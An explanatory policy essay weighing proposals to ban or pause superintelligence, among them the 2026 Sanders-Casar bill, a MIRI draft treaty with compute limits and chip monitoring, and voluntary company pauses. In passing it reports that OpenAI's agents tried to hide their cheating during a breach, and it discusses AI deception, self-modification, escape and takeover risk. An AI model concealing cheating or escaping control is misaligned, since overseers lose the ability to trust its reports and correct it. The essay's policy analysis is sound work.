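The October 2025 statement against superintelligence is a single sentence calling for a ban on its development until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. The Pro-Human AI Declaration later repeated both conditions. Tens of thousands of people signed the October statement, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

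The signatories place the whole burden of proof on those who want to build, but do not say who would measure the consensus. If consensus meant that 90% of AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 1% or less, the ban would stay in force, because only about a quarter did so in the 2024 AI Impacts survey. Even if most researchers later came to agree, a minority of just over a tenth could keep the ban in place. The Philippine ruling on Golden Rice created a similar problem. The requirement for public support is just as unclear, because voters in one country might accept a risk that voters in another had rejected.

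### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a US law that would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The proposal would apply the strong version of the precautionary principle, with a government department as the judge.

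The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure the head of the department would adjust every year. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that was not already released. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar would stop projects at the same number of operations that Europe uses to decide which models need extra testing.

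The permanent ban depends on a definition that the sponsors have already changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

This is a poor definition of superintelligence, because a system that merely equals an ordinary person would meet it. The leading chatbots already translate, write programs and answer exam questions at least as well as most adults. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning.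 If Brockman was right, the first definition covered Astra, and the new department would have had to supervise the destruction of a product that customers were about to use.

Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces the release that accompanied the bill on 23 September. The release describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". This wording is better, but the result still depends on which humans a court compares the AI with. The verdicts in the table are judgments about the leading models of late 2026.

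| Definition | Compared with an ordinary adult | Compared with the best specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Probably covers them | Arguable, since they match specialists in some fields |
| 23 September: exceeds humans across most domains | Arguable, depending on which domains count | Probably doesn't cover them |

The doubtful cases matter because American courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. A programmer facing 20 years in prison would have a strong reason to challenge the law on that ground.

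The bill also covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, regardless of how it compares with people at other tasks. This provision is closer to what Sanders and Casar fear. But prosecutors would struggle to prove that a system had this ability unless the system had already used it, when a trial would be too late to prevent the harm.

Another clause would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Axios notes that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face breach. If the ability to deceive is enough to trigger the ban, this clause could cover nearly every capable chatbot, making it much broader than the ban on superintelligence itself. A workable version would need a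 testable threshold, such as a limit on how often a model misleads users about what it has done.

The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. A president who disliked regulation could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by filling them and approving weak rules. Sanders's March bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) had set a different condition. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. That left the decision with elected legislators, but Congress can fail to pass a law for decades.

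The ban on superintelligence has no such condition, so only a new law could lift it, even if every scientist agreed that a particular design was safe. People who think handing over control is wrong, however well machines would govern, may welcome this. Those who support precaution for its option value have less reason to, because they want to wait for evidence and then act on it.

### A draft international agreement

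Scher and his co-authors at MIRI drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. Its restrictions depend on the amount of computation used in training, which inspectors can measure before anyone knows what a model can do. The agreement would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for training with between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller projects would need neither, and people could keep using existing AI.

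The draft agreement's upper limit on training is a tenth of the American bill's figure. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both would have broken the agreement's limit but would not have come under the American pause. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

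| Instrument | Trigger | Burden of proof | What it forbids | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Listed uses; 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose models | Developers assess and reduce risks, usually without needing approval | Some uses, such as social scoring | No end date, but regular reviews |
| 2025 statement | An attempt to build superintelligence | Supporters must convince scientists and the public | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
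| US bill: ban | Superhuman ability, or ability to disempower humanity | Prosecutors must show that a system fits the definition | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Repeal |
| US bill: pause | 10²⁵ operations | Developers need approval once the pause ends | Training, modifying or newly deploying covered systems | A fully staffed department with safety rules |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10²² operations for monitoring, 10²⁴ for prohibition | Developers need approval between the limits; no evidence excuses them above | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Safe ways to develop superintelligence, possibly after decades |

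A limit on training is much easier to apply than a definition of superintelligence, but it is a crude substitute. It would stop a large model that only forecast the weather, and might miss a small one made powerful by a new method.

### The objection from the ITIF

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that favours an "innovation principle", responded to the bill as soon as Sanders and Casar announced it. In the foundation's statement (ITIF, 2026), its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for American families. He called these benefits tangible and many of the worst risks speculative. He also said China would not stop just because the United States did, so a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage and "do nothing to eliminate the underlying risks".

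Casar can answer the first point because the bill does not cover smaller AI systems, and he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. Many specialised medical models need far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But a hospital that wanted to fine-tune one of the largest models on its own records would have to wait. Castro's comparison of tangible benefits with speculative risks is also uneven, because the bill would not take away benefits already in use, and the ones it would delay are predictions too.

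Castro's argument about China is stronger, and people on the other side accept much of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt must be global, while Castro concludes that America should stay ahead.

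Sanders and Casar would start the American pause immediately and have the government negotiate with other countries in the meantime. They could instead write a law that took effect only when China adopted an equivalent one. This would answer most of Castro's objection about China, but either government could then block the pause by doing nothing.

### The race as a game

President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. A simple game shows how the incentive to race changes when superintelligence may also destroy the winner. Without that risk, every country would have to race.

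In this example with invented numbers, two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence. If only one builds it, that country gains 40 and the other loses 40. If both build it, these effects cancel out. In a catastrophe, each country loses 1,000, whoever causes it. A catastrophe is more likely in a race because both countries take less care. The table shows one country's expected result at two levels of risk.

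| Own choice | Low risk, rival refuses | Low risk, rival builds | High risk, rival refuses | High risk, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −60 | 0 | −140 |
| Build | 20 | −50 | −60 | −130 |

At the low level, the chance of catastrophe is 2% if one country builds and 5% if both do. This creates a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by building, whatever its rival does, but both then end up at −50 instead of the 0 they would get if neither built.

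The high level is 10% for one builder and 13% for two. At that level, a country should refuse if its rival refuses and build only if its rival builds, so neither would want to cheat on an agreement that the other was keeping. A country should refuse if it thinks its rival is more than about 14% likely to refuse too. At 5% for one builder and 8% for two, it would need to think this more than 50% likely.

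Much of the argument about China is therefore about the size of the risk. If both governments thought the risk was high, they would mainly need to reassure each other, but if they thought it was low, they would also need to punish cheating. A country that builds alone in the low-risk case gains 20, so if inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than 40. Fear in one government also isn't enough, because a rival that believed the low-risk numbers would still build.

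The game leaves out smaller countries, and companies that might defy their own governments. It is also played only once. Countries that deal with each other for years usually find it easier to cooperate because they can punish cheating later, but this threat does not work against a country whose superintelligence has already given it control of everything.

### Counting chips

Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few suppliers, so Scher and colleagues propose verifying the agreement by monitoring the chips. Governments would locate existing chips through sales records, intelligence, electricity use and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a powerful Nvidia chip) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

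At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips so they could tell whether a company was running an existing model or training a new one. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might do some of this checking, which would reduce the number of inspections.

If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cluster at the 16-chip limit would take roughly two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, long enough for someone to notice or report the project. But it would reach 10²², the level at which a developer needs approval, in about a week. A developer that secretly linked ten such clusters would have 160 chips, costing about $5 million, and could reach the upper limit in about ten weeks if the connections were fast enough.

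Counting chips could probably prevent a secret project on the scale of today's largest models, but would be less reliable against modest violations. That may be enough for safety for a while, since models trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ operations already exist and have not led to an AI takeover.

### Keeping a ban for decades

The limit would become less effective as researchers found better training methods. If they doubled the efficiency of training every year, after ten years a developer could get as much from 10²⁴ operations as from about 10²⁷ today. To keep the abilities of permitted systems constant, the coalition would have to lower the limit to about 10²¹ operations, which 16 chips could reach in less than a day. It would then have to monitor everyone who owned half a million dollars' worth of equipment.

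For this reason Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Enforcing this ban would be much harder than counting chips, because a better training method may fit on a few pages and its inventor may have been working on something harmless.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970, so countries can sustain restrictions for decades. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and built a bomb. Although the world has survived these failures, it might not survive one country building an uncontrollable superintelligence.

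Even a ban that is unlikely to collapse in any given year may not last. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 67% chance of lasting 20 years and a 36% chance of lasting 50. A ban meant to last until researchers solve the safety problem is therefore more realistic than one meant to last forever, provided they keep working on it.

### How a pause could do harm

Nick Bostrom warned in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. The American bill would bar companies from fine-tuning covered models during the pause. Read literally, this would prevent a company from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault. Researchers also fine-tune models to study how bad behaviour arises, as Anthropic did when it trained one with a flawed reward system. A pause that stopped such experiments would waste much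 of the time it was meant to provide, so legislators should exempt supervised safety work.

A pause on training can also lead to a sudden jump in AI ability when it ends. Suppose companies keep buying chips during the pause and their computing power doubles each year. After three years, they could train models with eight times as much computing power as before, without having studied any models in between. Governments could prevent this by limiting chips as well as training, or by raising the limit on training in stages when the pause ends.

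Some developers might move to countries with weaker rules, taking their knowledge with them. The bill's sponsors propose export controls and cooperation with allies, which would make it harder for these developers to get chips. But countries that wanted their own AI industry would then have a reason to make their own chips, and Washington would lose some influence as they succeeded.

The most serious drawback may be political, since a government that can inspect every large computer and question researchers about their work could use those powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, though they think less than the current race does. They also accept that it would give up useful AI, end America's lead, impose costs on companies and investors, and might expose secrets to inspectors. The council in charge would begin with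 only two members, the United States and China. This would speed up decisions but give everyone else little say. People who want humanity to remain in control could reasonably demand courts, public reports and a wider membership before they supported the agreement.

A pause would also favour large companies. The bill would let models already on the market stay there but prevent new competitors from training their own. If the pause lasted several years, today's leaders might become very hard to challenge.

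### What companies did voluntarily

AI companies once promised to take some precautions themselves. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes a Meta pledge to "stop development" and an OpenAI pledge to "halt further development" if their systems became too capable for the available safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling its models or delay releasing them in similar circumstances.

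Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This matches the reasoning of the low-risk game, in which a developer gains nothing by stopping while its rival continues. But a pledge with this exception stops applying when the race is closest, which is probably when companies are most tempted to cut corners on safety.

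Yet some companies stopped parts of their work that summer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI stopped training its latest models in late September after further incidents and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

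The sponsors' claim on 3 September that none of these companies had taken meaningful steps was therefore too harsh. The companies were able to pause, at least briefly, despite competition. But each acted after something had gone wrong, and each decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to continue. Casar told reporters that relying on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

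### Washington and Beijing at the end of 2026

Sanders introduced the bill as S. 5493 on 23 September, Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, and both were still in committee in November, according to The Standard. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the proposal, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

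Milder proposals have more support from both parties. Common Dreams reported that the Stop Rogue AI Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House, would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* adds that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, and his administration has ruled out mandatory licensing.

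Campaigners are also pressing for bans elsewhere. In Britain one supporter compared superintelligence to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November, Reuters reported. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped system for an attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either country may build or provide any of the inspections that the draft agreement would need.

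Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. If it passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.
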